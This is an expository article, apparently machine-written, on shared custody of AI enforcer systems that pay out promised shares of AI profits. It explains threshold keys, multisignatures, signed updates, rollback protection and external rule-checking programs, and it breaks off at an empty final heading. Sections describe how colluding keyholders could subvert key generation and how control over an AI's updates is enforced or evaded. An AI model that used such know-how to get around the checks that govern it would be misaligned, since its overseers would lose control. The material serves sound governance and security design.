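# Distributing custody of AI enforcement systems through threshold keys and multi-party control

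## Why an AI enforcer needs a custodian

An AI enforcer is an AI system built to carry out a promise. For instance, a company or a government might promise the public a share of future AI profits and use an enforcer to calculate, collect and pay out the amount due. The main attraction of such a system is that it keeps carrying out the promise even when that becomes expensive. But somebody has to look after it, and whoever can rewrite it, switch it off or feed it false figures can still break the promise. One possible remedy is shared custody, in which several parties each hold a key and nobody can change the system until enough of them agree.

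Interest in such promises comes largely from a forecast about wages. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect that once machines can do every economically valuable task, income will move from workers to the owners of capital, especially of computing hardware and robots. Few people own much of either. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, they put American incomes before redistribution at 0.42, wealth at 0.75 and holdings of public company shares above 0.9. They conclude that only policies that reach the returns on capital will narrow the gap for long. A separate problem is whether the people who announce such a policy will still carry it out once the sums are enormous.

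Under the plan in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic will commit 5% of its shares to a fund, set up as a company it wholly owns, if its stockholders approve. Its board may add 2% for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a set baseline. OpenAI has discussed donating between 1% and 5% of its equity to seed a national wealth fund, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, found that the two companies had not yet decided who would choose the beneficiaries or how open the schemes would be.

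OpenAI had earlier made a promise of this type, capping early investors' returns at 100 times their stake and assigning anything beyond that to its nonprofit parent. Market Memo's *Breaking down Anthropic's ownership* recounts that the company dropped the cap in October 2025 because investors wanted something simpler and easier to trade. The nonprofit still controls OpenAI, so this is not a clear case of a broken promise, but the cap was removed before OpenAI became profitable enough for it to matter.

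### The commitment problem

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when others believe that the party making it will follow through. A promise to share wealth later can fail this test even if the promiser is sincere today, a difficulty political economists call the commitment problem. By the time payment is due, the promiser will be richer and stronger, the public will have less bargaining power, and the payment will be larger.

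The Coase theorem holds that parties who can bargain freely and without transaction costs will reach an efficient deal, whoever holds the rights at the outset. Daron Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) gives a general reason why this does not carry over to politics. Bargains need someone to enforce them, and nobody stands above the holder of political power to do so. A ruler who can enforce everyone else's contracts can also ignore its own, so rulers and ruled may fail to strike the bargain that would give them the largest total to divide.

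The political scientist Robert Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, works through the mechanism with a simple model. Two sides divide a new pie in every round. Either may fight to impose a division, at a cost that destroys part of what there is to share. They can bind themselves to today's split but not to tomorrow's. Write *W* for what the declining side can secure by fighting now, *W′* for what it could secure by fighting next round, *π* for today's pie and *δ* for the discount on future gains. The stronger side can credibly offer the whole of today's pie plus whatever the other could still extract by force tomorrow, and nothing beyond that. Bargaining therefore breaks down when

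*W* > *π* + *δW′*.

Suppose the declining side can get 50 by acting now and only 10 by waiting, that today's pie is 30, and that nobody discounts the future. The best credible offer is 40, which is all of today's pie plus the 10 from waiting. The declining side therefore fights, even if a deal worth 55 to it over several years would leave both sides better off, because it has no reason to believe the later instalments will arrive.

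In an example Powell takes from Acemoglu and James Robinson's work on coups, the rich are the ones who receive the promise. A poor majority holds power and offers the elite low taxes. During an economic slump, the elite has little to lose from a coup, so the majority makes a generous offer. But both sides know that good times will probably return, that the threat of a coup will then fade, and that the majority will raise taxes again. The elite therefore strikes during the slump.

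A laboratory experiment gives the theory some support. In *The Political Coase Theorem*, Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas had participants bargain under different opportunities to bind themselves. More opportunities led to better outcomes for the group, even when one side had more of them than the other. Because laboratory stakes are small, the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Powell concedes that the mechanism needs a very large shift in power, larger than everything the two sides save by not fighting, and that this may look implausible in ordinary politics, where a side that is losing ground can rearm.

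AI may be the case where the shift in power is large enough. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) models humans who can halt the move to more capable AI while they still have leverage, either because the AI needs what they supply or because they can seriously harm it. They halt if they expect the later bargain to leave them worse off than the present one. These wasteful halts would disappear if the side gaining power could bind itself to giving the other side a share in the future. Mohseni assumes rather than derives that human leverage shrinks as AI improves, and most of the model concerns AI systems with goals of their own. But the model also covers AI that remains a tool, where the side gaining power is whoever controls the AI, such as a company promising to share its profits. Mohseni's advice on timing applies there too. The commitment device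 should be built while the weaker side can still say no, because one built later will reflect the stronger side's terms.

### Handing the promise to a machine

A party about to become dominant can try to reassure others in two ways. It can give them believable evidence that it would not want to abuse its position, or it can change its options so that abuse would not benefit it or would be impossible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which describes both approaches for a United States close to a decisive AI advantage over its rivals, calls steps that make abuse impossible "foreclosure guarantees". An AI enforcer is an attempt at such a guarantee.

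Contracts are the usual tool for this, but *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that they leave cases unspecified and cost a lot to enforce. A promise to share AI profits, for example, would almost immediately raise the question of whether profit includes the earnings of a drug that the company's model designed, or the advertising revenue of a search engine that the model now runs. A formula written this year may fit badly in ten years. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that AI agents could help, because they can act on conditions too complicated to write out in full.

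*Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, by Anni Leskelä, compares several commitment devices. Simple automatic ones are easy for outsiders to check, but they cannot represent complex deals and they respond badly to surprises; automated nuclear warning systems have come close to triggering launches because of unusual weather. A highly capable arbitrator could judge harder cases, and if several parties build it together, each can be fairly confident that no other has secretly biased it. Leskelä is writing about AI systems bargaining with one another and mostly leaves aside promises to humans, but the argument for joint construction does not depend on who the builders are. However, joint construction only protects the system at launch, and the people who maintain it over the following years could still bias it.

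The same gap appears in Leskelä's discussion of delegation. A firm can make a threat to stay in a market more believable by hiring a manager whose only task is to keep it there, regardless of profits. The threat loses its force if the owners can change the manager's instructions. An AI enforcer that the promiser can re-instruct has the same defect, so it makes the promise no more believable. Mohseni makes a similar point about law, arguing that whether rules still bind after the weaker party has lost its leverage depends on who or what enforces them.

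### What a promise-breaker would have to control

An AI enforcer might run a fund that pays the public a fixed share of a company's AI profits. It would read the company's accounts, calculate the share, collect the money and pay it out. Someone who wanted to stop or reduce the payments could target any of five things.

The most obvious part of an AI enforcer that needs a custodian is its rules, which set the share of profit owed, define profit and specify who gets paid. Anyone who can edit them can cut the share from a tenth to a hundredth.

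The enforcer's behavior also depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Retraining could lead it to read the same definition of profit more narrowly without any change to the published rules. Outsiders would find this harder to notice, because people cannot read weights as they read a contract. According to *Conditional Recall*, one known problem with promises made in code is that the owner may modify the program after the other side has inspected it.

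The enforcer also needs machines, power and someone to maintain them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives an example of a commitment failing at this level, in which developers train the commitment into an agent's weights but the user can still shut the agent down. An operator may also profit while leaving the system running. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, describe how this happens on blockchains, shared ledgers that can run programs. The party that decides the order of transactions sees what others are about to do and can insert its own trade just ahead of theirs, taking money from the people relying on the system even though every program runs as written.

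The fourth problem is that the enforcer has no information about profits beyond what the accounts show. If the public's share is a tenth and the company earns $100 billion, the public should receive $10 billion. But if the company books $60 billion of that with an affiliate the enforcer can't monitor, the enforcer will correctly calculate a tenth of the remaining $40 billion, and the public will receive only $4 billion. Sun and colleagues treat this as a separate weakness from credibility, since a perfectly binding device can still act on false reports. They add that an intermediary who vouches for the reports has a reason to take bribes when no single participant can prove the cheating.

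Finally, an enforcer can calculate the right sum but be unable to pay it because the account is empty or frozen. This risk depends partly on the legal form of the entity that holds the money. Pollard and Grantham-Philips report that the type of company Anthropic chose for its fund leaves the owner more control than a foundation would, and is exempt from the rule that foundations distribute at least 5% of their endowment's value. Anthropic says it chose this form for flexibility, and it may use that flexibility generously. But Anthropic, which made the promise, still owns the entity that holds the shares.

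These five points of control allow three ways of reneging on the promise. *Altering* the enforcer means changing its rules or weights so that it pays less. *Letting it lapse* means neglecting to replace failing machines or to renew its legal authority when it runs out. *Going around* it means leaving it intact and running while moving the profits, records or money out of its reach.

The distinction matters because a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others. Sun and colleagues describe two ways to assure people that a device still works as its makers promised. One is a cryptographic proof that the agreed program really ran, which in 2023 made neural networks about the size of GPT-2, a small early language model, 10 to 20 times slower to run. The other is to watch for breaches and punish them. This adds less overhead but fails when a single breach is profitable enough, and they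 cite incidents with losses of $20 million. A fund that collects a share of all AI profits would be a far bigger prize. Proofs would be worth the slowdown there, at least against altering, but they would not reveal the affiliate with the missing $60 billion. Leskelä makes the same complaint about automatic devices in general, since a clever party can arrange the surroundings of even a solid mechanism so that defection remains possible.

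### Six keys out of nine

*Custody* is the practical power to change, copy, run or stop the enforcer. It depends on access rather than ownership, so an engineer with the administrator's password has custody even without owning any shares. The definition includes copying because someone with a copy could retrain it and persuade the banks to take instructions from the new version.

In the fund, nine *keyholders* share custody. A keyholder may be a person or a body, such as a court, a trade union, a ministry or the company itself. The system accepts a change only if at least six keyholders authorise it. This minimum is the *threshold*, and any group that meets it is a *quorum*. Any four keyholders form a *blocking coalition*, because if they refuse, only five remain to authorise the change. Cryptographers can split a key so that fewer than six shares reveal nothing about it, so the rule does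 not depend only on keyholders choosing to follow it.

The company can no longer alter the enforcer alone. It needs five other signatures if it holds one of the keys, and six if it holds none. The rule protects less well against the enforcer's authority lapsing, and can even make a lapse more likely. If that authority expired unless six keyholders renewed it, the four who can veto a bad change could also end the fund by doing nothing. The rule also doesn't prevent bypassing the enforcer, which requires no keys.

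Even the protection against altering depends on the six keyholders. Mohseni finds that control over something an AI system depends on, such as chips, gives leverage only to the people who hold that control. In a worked example, a small controlling group stays secure until the AI is nearly independent, while everyone else comes to depend much sooner on how that group chooses to treat them. The nine keyholders are also a small group, and most of the public that the fund pays is outside it. Sharing custody may therefore move the power to renege from the company to any six keyholders who find a reason to use it, rather than remove that power.

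## How a key is split among several holders

The six-of-nine rule depends on digital signatures. A signer keeps a large secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check its signatures. If the machines running the enforcer accept a change only when it carries a valid signature, whoever has the private key controls the enforcer's rules and weights. One way to enforce the six-of-nine rule is to give each of the nine keyholders only a share of that key.

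### Shamir's scheme

Padlocks could achieve the same effect, but they would hardly be practical. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only if at least six of them are present. They need 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. The fund's nine keyholders would need 126 locks, and each would carry 56 keys. Under Shamir's scheme, each holder instead keeps a single number no longer than the secret.

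The scheme works because two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general *k* points determine a curve of degree *k* − 1. A dealer draws a random curve that crosses the vertical axis at the secret, and gives each holder one other point on it. Any *k* holders can work out the curve and read off the secret.

Take five holders and a threshold of three. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17, so that 33 becomes 16. The secret is 7. The dealer picks two more numbers at random, here 3 and 5, and forms

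*q*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* + 5*x*².

The shares are the values of *q* at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which come to 15, 16, 10, 14 and 11. To recover the secret, three holders add up their shares with weights that depend only on which three they are. For the first three holders the weights are 3, −3 and 1:

3 × 15 − 3 × 16 + 1 × 10 = 7.

Each holder's weight is the value at zero of the parabola that equals 1 at that holder's position and 0 at the other two. For holder 1, this is (0 − 2)(0 − 3) divided by (1 − 2)(1 − 3), or 6/2, which is 3.

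Suppose that holders 1 and 2 try to find the secret without a third holder. They can calculate 3 × 15 − 3 × 16 = −3, so they know that the secret is the third share minus 3. If the secret is 7, holder 3 has 10. If it is 0, holder 3 has 3, and if it is 8, holder 3 has 11. Each of the 17 possible secrets goes with exactly one value of the missing share, and because the dealer chose the curve at random, all 17 are equally likely. A faster computer would not help holders 1 and 2, because their two shares contain no information about the secret.

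The fund would use a curve of degree five. With one common type of signature, it would also replace the prime number 17 with one that is 76 digits long. Shamir also points out that one holder can receive several shares and so count as more than one person.

Shamir's example is a company that signs its cheques digitally. Any three executives insert their cards into a machine, which rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and erases the key. A single party could still take the whole key, because the dealer who split it knew it from the start, and whoever controls the machine can copy it before it is erased.

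### Making a key that nobody has seen

A dealer can also cheat by handing out shares that do not lie on a single curve, in which case some quorums would recover the key and others would get nonsense. To rule this out, the dealer publishes each coefficient in a disguised form. In the small example, the dealer could publish 8 to the power of each coefficient, modulo 103. The coefficients 7, 3 and 5 become 72, 100 and 14. Holder 2, whose share is 16, calculates 8¹⁶ = 13 and compares it with

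72 × 100² × 14⁴ = 13 (mod 103).

Multiplying powers of 8 adds their exponents, so the right-hand side is 8 to the power of 7 + 3 × 2 + 5 × 4, and that exponent is what the share should be. A false share of 12 would have given 81. With numbers this small, anyone could recover the exponent by trying all 17 powers. With 76-digit exponents, no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer do this in a useful time.

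The same check makes it possible to do without a dealer. *REACTIVE*, by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, describes this for verifiable election systems, where several trustees share the key that decrypts the votes. Each trustee chooses a secret and deals shares of it to all the others, then checks the shares it receives and adds them up. The total is that trustee's share of a key equal to the sum of all the secrets. If three trustees choose 4, 9 and 11, the key is 24, or 7 modulo 17. Nobody performs that addition, because nobody knows more than one of the three numbers.

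The best-known version, by the cryptographer Torben Pedersen, is secure only if *n* is at least 2*k* − 1, so a threshold of six needs at least eleven holders, and the fund has nine. A dishonest holder can wait until the others have published their disguised secrets, pick a key pair, and then publish whatever number makes the combined public key match the one they picked. The dishonest holder doesn't know the secret behind that number and so can't deal genuine shares of it, but can invent shares that pass the check as long as fewer than *k* honest holders are checking. Benaloh and colleagues work through a case with three trustees who must all agree, and note that the attack extends to any setting where the honest holders are too few to reconstruct the dishonest ones' secrets. In the fund, four colluding keyholders would leave only five honest ones, so the four could leave the setup ceremony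 with the whole key, when they should at most be able to block a change.

A simple remedy is for all the holders to commit to their numbers before anyone reveals one. Another is for each holder to supply a cryptographic proof of knowing the secret behind their number. But the flaw is easy to miss. Benaloh and colleagues found that a published security proof for an election protocol had overlooked it. Belenios, a voting system that cited the proof, was safe only because its designers had departed from the published protocol and added a check of their own.

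Benaloh and colleagues worry more about the trustees, who in real elections usually run identical software from a single supplier and press the buttons they are told to press. Corrupt software could show them everything they expect to see while leaking their shares. If the company that promised the money also supplied the nine keyholders' devices, it might hold all nine shares without anyone noticing. Benaloh and colleagues know of no election in which trustees bring their own devices and software, and they doubt that the practice will spread. A fund handling billions could more easily pay for several independent versions of the software than a local election office, but someone would have to insist on this before the key is created.

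### Signing without assembling the key

FROST lets the holders sign while each share stays where it is. If they had to assemble the key to sign, it would be of little use that nobody had seen it before. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), also known as RFC 9591, specifies the protocol.

It builds on a type of signature named after the cryptographer Claus Schnorr. A lone signer with private key *s* picks a random number *r*, to be used once, and publishes a disguised version of it. The signer then puts that disguised number, the public key and the message through a hash function, which scrambles them into a number *c* that nobody can choose in advance. The signature consists of the disguised *r* together with

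*z* = *r* + *cs*.

Anyone with the public key can check *z* without learning *r* or *s*. Since the formula contains only one multiplication by the key and one addition, several holders can calculate it in pieces. Each holder takes their own random number and adds *c* times their weight times their share.

Suppose the first three holders in the example pick the random numbers 4, 6 and 9, and that *c* is 2. Holder 1 sends 4 + 2 × 3 × 15, which is 9 modulo 17. Holder 2 sends 6 − 2 × 3 × 16, which is 12, and holder 3 sends 9 + 2 × 1 × 10, which is also 12. The sum is 33, which is 16 modulo 17. A single signer with the key 7 and the random number 4 + 6 + 9, which is 2, would get 2 + 2 × 7 = 16. The three holders therefore produce the same signature without ever reconstructing the key.

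In FROST, each holder picks two random numbers rather than one, and ties the second to the message and to the list of everyone taking part. This blocks a forgery that worked against similar earlier schemes. The holders send disguised versions of these numbers in a first round and their parts of the signature in a second. They must then delete the random numbers, because using them twice can expose a share. A coordinator adds up the parts of the signature without needing a share.

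One uncooperative signer can spoil a signing attempt by sending a malformed part or nothing at all. The coordinator can identify a malformed part by checking it against that holder's public information, then start again with someone else. In the fund, this works around up to three saboteurs. FROST cannot determine whether the message should be signed. Connolly and colleagues leave that check to the application, and it is likely to be the harder part of approving an update to an AI system.

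### One joint signature or six separate ones

A simpler design gives each of the nine keyholders an ordinary private key. The enforcer's machines store the nine public keys and accept a change that carries valid signatures from any six holders. This scheme, called a multisignature, needs no joint key generation or rounds of messages between the holders.

A threshold signature reveals less than a multisignature. A FROST signature looks exactly like one signer's, so an outsider cannot tell which holders took part or even that there were several. That may protect a keyholder who approves an unpopular but proper change, but it would also protect six who agreed to cut the public's share from a tenth to a hundredth. Nine holders can form 84 different groups of six, and the signature does not show which group signed. A multisignature on the same change would identify all six signers. Some secret-sharing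 schemes can trace colluding holders, but Shamir's basic scheme cannot.

Multisignature and threshold schemes also handle changes of membership differently. Replacing a keyholder in a multisignature scheme means editing the list of keys on every machine, and the old key stops working on each machine once its list is updated. With a threshold signature, the machines store only one public key, which can stay the same for years while the holders redistribute the shares among themselves. This is convenient if the machines are numerous or hard to reach, but it does not disable the shares that former members keep.

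The multisignature looks like the better choice for the fund. The public has more to lose from anonymous keyholders than to gain from their privacy, and the company would probably know who all nine were anyway. A threshold signature makes more sense where the receiving system can check only one signature or where space is limited.

### Old shares and new keyholders

Given enough time, even a thief of modest ability might collect six shares. Shamir proposed changing the shares without changing the secret, by drawing a new curve through the same point on the vertical axis. In the small example, adding *x* + 2*x*² to the original formula gives 7 + 4*x* + 7*x*². The five shares become 1, 9, 14, 16 and 15, and the first three still combine to 7. A thief who had stolen the old shares of holders 1 and 2 and the new share of holder 3 would calculate 3 × 15 − 3 × 16 + 14 and get 11 instead of 7.

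In 1995 Amir Herzberg and colleagues showed how holders can regularly refresh their shares without a dealer, a method called proactive secret sharing. Each holder deals out shares of zero, and everyone adds what they receive to their existing share. This changes every share but not the secret, because the holders have only added zeros to it. A thief must then obtain six shares between one refresh and the next, rather than at any time. The protection depends on the holders erasing their old shares after each refresh.

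The same condition causes trouble when keyholders leave. Shamir notes that a departing executive's share is gone only once even that executive cannot access it, and nobody can prove that they have forgotten a number or destroyed every copy of it. If the fund never refreshed its shares, a former keyholder would keep as much power as a current one, and the replacement would be a tenth holder, with the threshold still at six.

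Refreshing the shares at each handover fixes part of this, because a former holder's share no longer works with the current ones. But six former holders from the same period can still combine their old shares to recover the real key, because refreshing doesn't change it. If the fund replaced all nine keyholders every five years, after thirty years there would be six retired boards, any of which could still authorise a change if six of its members had kept their shares. Retired members might also be easier to bribe than current ones, because they would no longer have a position to lose.

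The remedy is to replace the key itself. The new holders generate a new key, a quorum of the old holders signs an instruction to trust it, and the machines stop accepting the old key. Every machine has to receive the instruction, because one that was offline at the time, or that an operator later restores from an old backup, will keep accepting commands from the old holders. The handover also needs six working shares of the old key, so it has to happen before too many holders lose theirs.

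### Where the standards stand

FROST is a published specification, but Connolly and colleagues state that it is not a standard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose standards for ordinary signatures much of the world follows, is the body most likely to recommend threshold schemes for official use. In *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, Brandão and Peralta (2026) ask researchers to submit designs with working code, measurements and notes on patents. The designs' output must be interchangeable with that of the ordinary version, so that a machine built to check NIST's existing signatures would also accept joint ones. The call will produce reference material to inform later recommendations, so a finished standard is still some way off.

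The process is also running late. In January 2026, Brandao (2026) announced in *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop* a plan for teams to submit full packages in October. By then, teams had given three rounds of preview talks on 60 proposals, and NIST had postponed setting the package deadline until after the last of the talks.

Much of the interest is in signatures that would resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could calculate a Schnorr private key directly from the public key. Shamir's secret sharing would be unaffected, since it does not depend on any calculation being hard, but an attacker would not need the shares and could sign without any keyholder, even where the rule requires six.

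NIST has two finished signature standards meant to withstand quantum computers. ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. Both are harder to split among several holders than Schnorr's formula. An ML-DSA signer must discard any attempted signature that would leak information about the key, and joint signers must run that check together on numbers none of them may see. SLH-DSA is hard to split because hash functions are designed to lack the arithmetic structure that lets holders add up their parts. Even so, three of the teams in NIST's process have proposed joint versions of ML-DSA, and others have proposed joint signing for hash-based signatures and for FALCON, a lattice scheme due to become a standard.

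The fund doesn't have to wait for them, because a multisignature works with any ordinary signature scheme. Its main drawback is the size of the signatures. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026), ML-DSA signatures are between 2,420 and 4,627 bytes, and SLH-DSA signatures are between 7,856 and 49,856. Six of the largest total about 300 kilobytes, which would be a burden on a payment card but is negligible next to an update to an AI model, whose weights can fill many gigabytes.

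### A promise that outlives its algorithms

A fund set up now to pay out for decades will probably need to change its signature scheme at least once. Confidence in a scheme can change quickly. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for attacking structured lattices, the kind that ML-DSA uses to save space and time. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that earlier practical attacks made essentially no use of this structure. The new attack uses it, and if engineers scaled the lattices up in a certain way, their security would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed.

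ML-DSA has not been broken. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of outside cryptographers, estimates that attacking even its smallest version would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. The speed-up applies as each block of the lattice grows, but ML-DSA keeps its blocks at a fixed size and gains strength by using more of them. On 3 December, NIST (2026) replied that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards, and urged organisations to adopt them faster.

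CIRG also thinks it's reasonable to expect better versions of the attack soon, though nobody yet knows whether they will make the schemes in use easier to break. This is compatible with NIST's confidence. An organisation choosing a signature scheme for the next few years can reasonably follow NIST, but the fund has to consider what several more decades of such research might produce.

On 2 December, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some older cryptographic schemes still in use, but that there was no immediate and widespread threat, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had found the weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results and do not affect NIST's quantum-resistant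 standards. Neither the agencies nor the companies have said which schemes are affected, so it is unclear whether FROST's are among them. The US government had already moved its deadline for leaving the older schemes from 2035 to 2030, according to Otto (2026) in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

CIRG recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and building systems in which any one of them is easy to replace. The fund could require every keyholder to sign twice, once with ML-DSA and once with SLH-DSA, so that an attacker would have to break both. Replacing a scheme is harder, because the enforcer's machines must be able to accept a new one, and anyone who can install it could install one that accepts a different set of keys. Replacement therefore needs at least the same six approvals as any other change. The fund also has to do it while the old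 signatures are still hard to forge, because an attacker who could forge them could also authorize a false replacement, and the machines would have no way to detect it.

### What the proofs leave out

In Shamir's scheme, fewer than *k* shares from the same refresh period, in this case five, leave every possible key equally likely, however much computing power an attacker has. The guarantee for signatures has more conditions. Five holders cannot sign for the fund as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one, the key generation was sound, and the devices do not leak.

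None of these results covers an attacker who controls six holders. Connolly and colleagues state that threshold schemes generally assume an attacker who controls strictly fewer holders than the threshold, and Brandão and Peralta promise security only up to a limit on the number of corrupt parties. The fund must therefore assume that no six of the nine holders will ever take a bribe, give in to a threat or find that they would all gain from a smaller payout, and cryptography provides no evidence for that assumption.

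A single failure can also do permanent damage. If six holders of Shamir shares meet in private, they can rebuild the key as well as sign with it, and each can keep a copy. From then on, any one of them can change the enforcer alone, and the other three keyholders will see only valid signatures.

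## How a quorum's consent is made binding on an AI system

Six valid signatures control the enforcer only if the machines that run it check for them before loading anything new, and if nobody can get the same result without going through those machines.

### From a proposal to a loaded update

One design for such a check comes from work on AI chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a "guarantee processor", a small computer in a tamper-resistant casing that monitors an AI chip and can stop it. The processor is meant to let AI developers make believable promises about their computing, for instance to foreign governments that want to limit the size of training runs. The paper is a research plan and doesn't describe working hardware, but its procedure for updating the processor's rules would suit the fund with few changes.

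Suppose someone proposes raising the public's share of profits from 10% to 12%. Engineers prepare the complete new file and compute its hash, a short fingerprint. The hash function in Petrie and Aarne's example turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing one digit in the file produces an unrelated fingerprint, and nobody knows how to make two files with the same fingerprint. Each keyholder who agrees signs the fingerprint. The proposer can then send the file and the signatures to the machine by any route, because any tampering would be detectable.

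The machine computes the fingerprint of the file it received and goes through the signatures one at a time. It skips signatures from anyone who is not on its list or has already been counted, and checks the rest against its stored public keys. It accepts the file as soon as the count of valid signatures reaches *k*, and rejects it if the signatures run out first. Suppose a package for the fund arrives with eight signatures. Five are from different current keyholders, one is a duplicate from one of those five, one is from a retired keyholder, and one is a forgery. The machine counts five valid signatures, which is fewer than *k*, so it rejects the package.

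Checking a change is harder for the keyholders than for the machine, because a fingerprint doesn't show what the file does. A keyholder who signs the 64 characters on the company's screen is trusting the company's description of the change. A careful keyholder would get the whole file, compute its fingerprint on separate equipment and compare the two fingerprints. This works well for written rules, which a lawyer can read. For model weights, matching fingerprints show only that everyone is signing the same file. Finding out how the new model behaves would take testing that a court or a trade union is rarely equipped to do.

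Petrie and Aarne's algorithm, as printed, also doesn't check a version number or a date. If six keyholders approve version 12, then find a loophole in it and approve version 13 a year later, the signatures on version 12 are still valid, and the company could reinstall it. Elsewhere in their report they describe the usual remedy, rollback protection, in which the machine keeps a version number in secure memory and rejects anything older.

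It is also hard to prove that keyholders have not signed something. Anyone can check the signatures on an approved update, but Petrie and Aarne think that proving no signature was made would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the private key. Six keyholders could therefore sign a cut in the public's share today and keep it secret until the company wanted to use it.

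### Changing the rules for changes

Different changes can require different thresholds. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a setting within a fixed range. The range has to be narrow because a large change to even a minor-looking setting can matter, such as changing how often the fund pays from every three months to every fifty years.

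An update can also change who may sign and how many signatures the machine requires. The fund will need such updates because keyholders retire and die, but they can undo every other protection. If the fund required eight signatures to cut the public's share but only six to change the list of signers, six keyholders could replace the three who objected with allies and then make the cut with nine signatures. Changing the list must therefore require at least as many signatures as any other decision the signers control.

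### Making the operator install an update

A signature check can block unapproved changes, but it cannot force anyone to install an approved one. If six keyholders approved a new definition of profit that covered the affiliate with the missing $60 billion, the company could leave the old version running.

Petrie and Aarne propose a licence that expires. The chip stops working if the licence isn't renewed in time, or if it requires a newer version than the one installed. The licence can arrive by any channel, so the machine does not have to be online. If licences last three months, an operator can ignore an update for up to three months. Shorter licences reduce that delay but make more work for everybody. The chip also needs a reliable way to measure time. It could count its own working cycles instead of using a clock, but then an operator could secretly leave it idle and save up running time.

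This is a renewal rule, under which authority lapses unless keyholders extend it. It works in Petrie and Aarne's case because the operator wants the chips to run, but the company in the fund might welcome the enforcer stopping. If the enforcer's own machines were licensed this way, the company's refusal to update would harm the public.

The fund could instead put the licence on something the company needs, such as the chips that run its commercial models, so that refusing an update would cost the company its revenue. But any four keyholders could then shut the business down by withholding the licence. That is far more power than the fund needs, and more than a company is likely to grant. Petrie and Aarne also consider a minimum set of permissions that no later update could revoke. This would limit this kind of threat, but nobody could then repair a flaw in those permissions without the users'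 cooperation.

### Keeping the rules outside the AI

The fund could limit the damage a retrained enforcer could do by borrowing a design from *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which takes the final decision away from the AI. The AI cannot act directly. It sends each command to a separate, much simpler program, which checks the command against a set of signed rules and passes it on, blocks it or replaces it with a safe alternative. In the paper's main example, the AI drives a car, and if it asks for a sharper turn than the speed allows, the program reduces the turn to the maximum angle. In the fund, the AI would estimate profits and propose a payment, and the program would raise any payment below a tenth of the estimate.

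To approve new rules, a signer plugs a USB key into a terminal that otherwise stays offline and can be kept switched off. The terminal computes the fingerprint of the rules and passes it to a chip in the USB key, which signs it without releasing the private key. The program checks the signature before it loads the rules. Wang and colleagues say the program could also require signatures from any *M* of *N* authorised people, which they compare to a parliamentary vote. Unlike Petrie and Aarne, they do not spell out how the signatures would be counted.

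Wang and colleagues give the rules and the program separate signatures, whereas Petrie and Aarne's signers approve a whole package of software. Separate signatures are useful because the rules are in something close to ordinary language, so a keyholder who cannot program could still read them before signing.

However, the rules must be exact, with no room for probability or judgement. A program can enforce "Pay at least a tenth of profit", but the AI would still decide whether profit includes the earnings of a drug that the company's model designed. A retrained AI could decide this differently, and the program would then take a tenth of the wrong profit figure.

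Wang and colleagues formally prove that an AI of unlimited intelligence could not get around their program, assuming that people can write adequate rules and that nobody attacks the hardware. The second assumption is reasonable if the attacker is software, but in the fund the most likely attacker is the company, which may own the building that houses the hardware.

### Recording who agreed

A multisignature shows who approved a change, but not what they had been told or why they agreed. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes a fuller record for when an AI agent has halted and a human must decide whether it may resume. The record has two parts: the system's account of its state, the time and the cause of the halt, and the human's name, decision, reason and scope. The human signs both parts together, so the system cannot invent an approval and nobody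 can swap the evidence later. In the version for several keyholders, at least *k* of them must sign the same two parts.

Fernandez tested this version with three keyholders in seven scenarios, each repeated 1,000 times. The software never accepted too few signatures, a forged signature or the same signer counted twice. When Fernandez submitted one valid approval 1,000 times, the software accepted it every time if it checked only that the approval was recent, but accepted only the first if it also required a new identification number. The fund would need both checks, because otherwise the company could take an approval for a one-off delay in payment and reuse it every quarter. The software also rejected any approval more than five minutes old, and the fund would need a longer limit because a committee of nine would rarely be that quick.

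Fernandez states that the record provides accountability, not access control. A keyholder with a valid key can sign a harmful decision, and the record will pass every check. If six keyholders cut the public's share, the record would show their names and reasons, but the cut would still take effect. The record also identifies keys rather than people, and Fernandez leaves stolen keys out of scope, so a keyholder who regretted a signature could claim that a thief had made it.

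### Encrypting the weights

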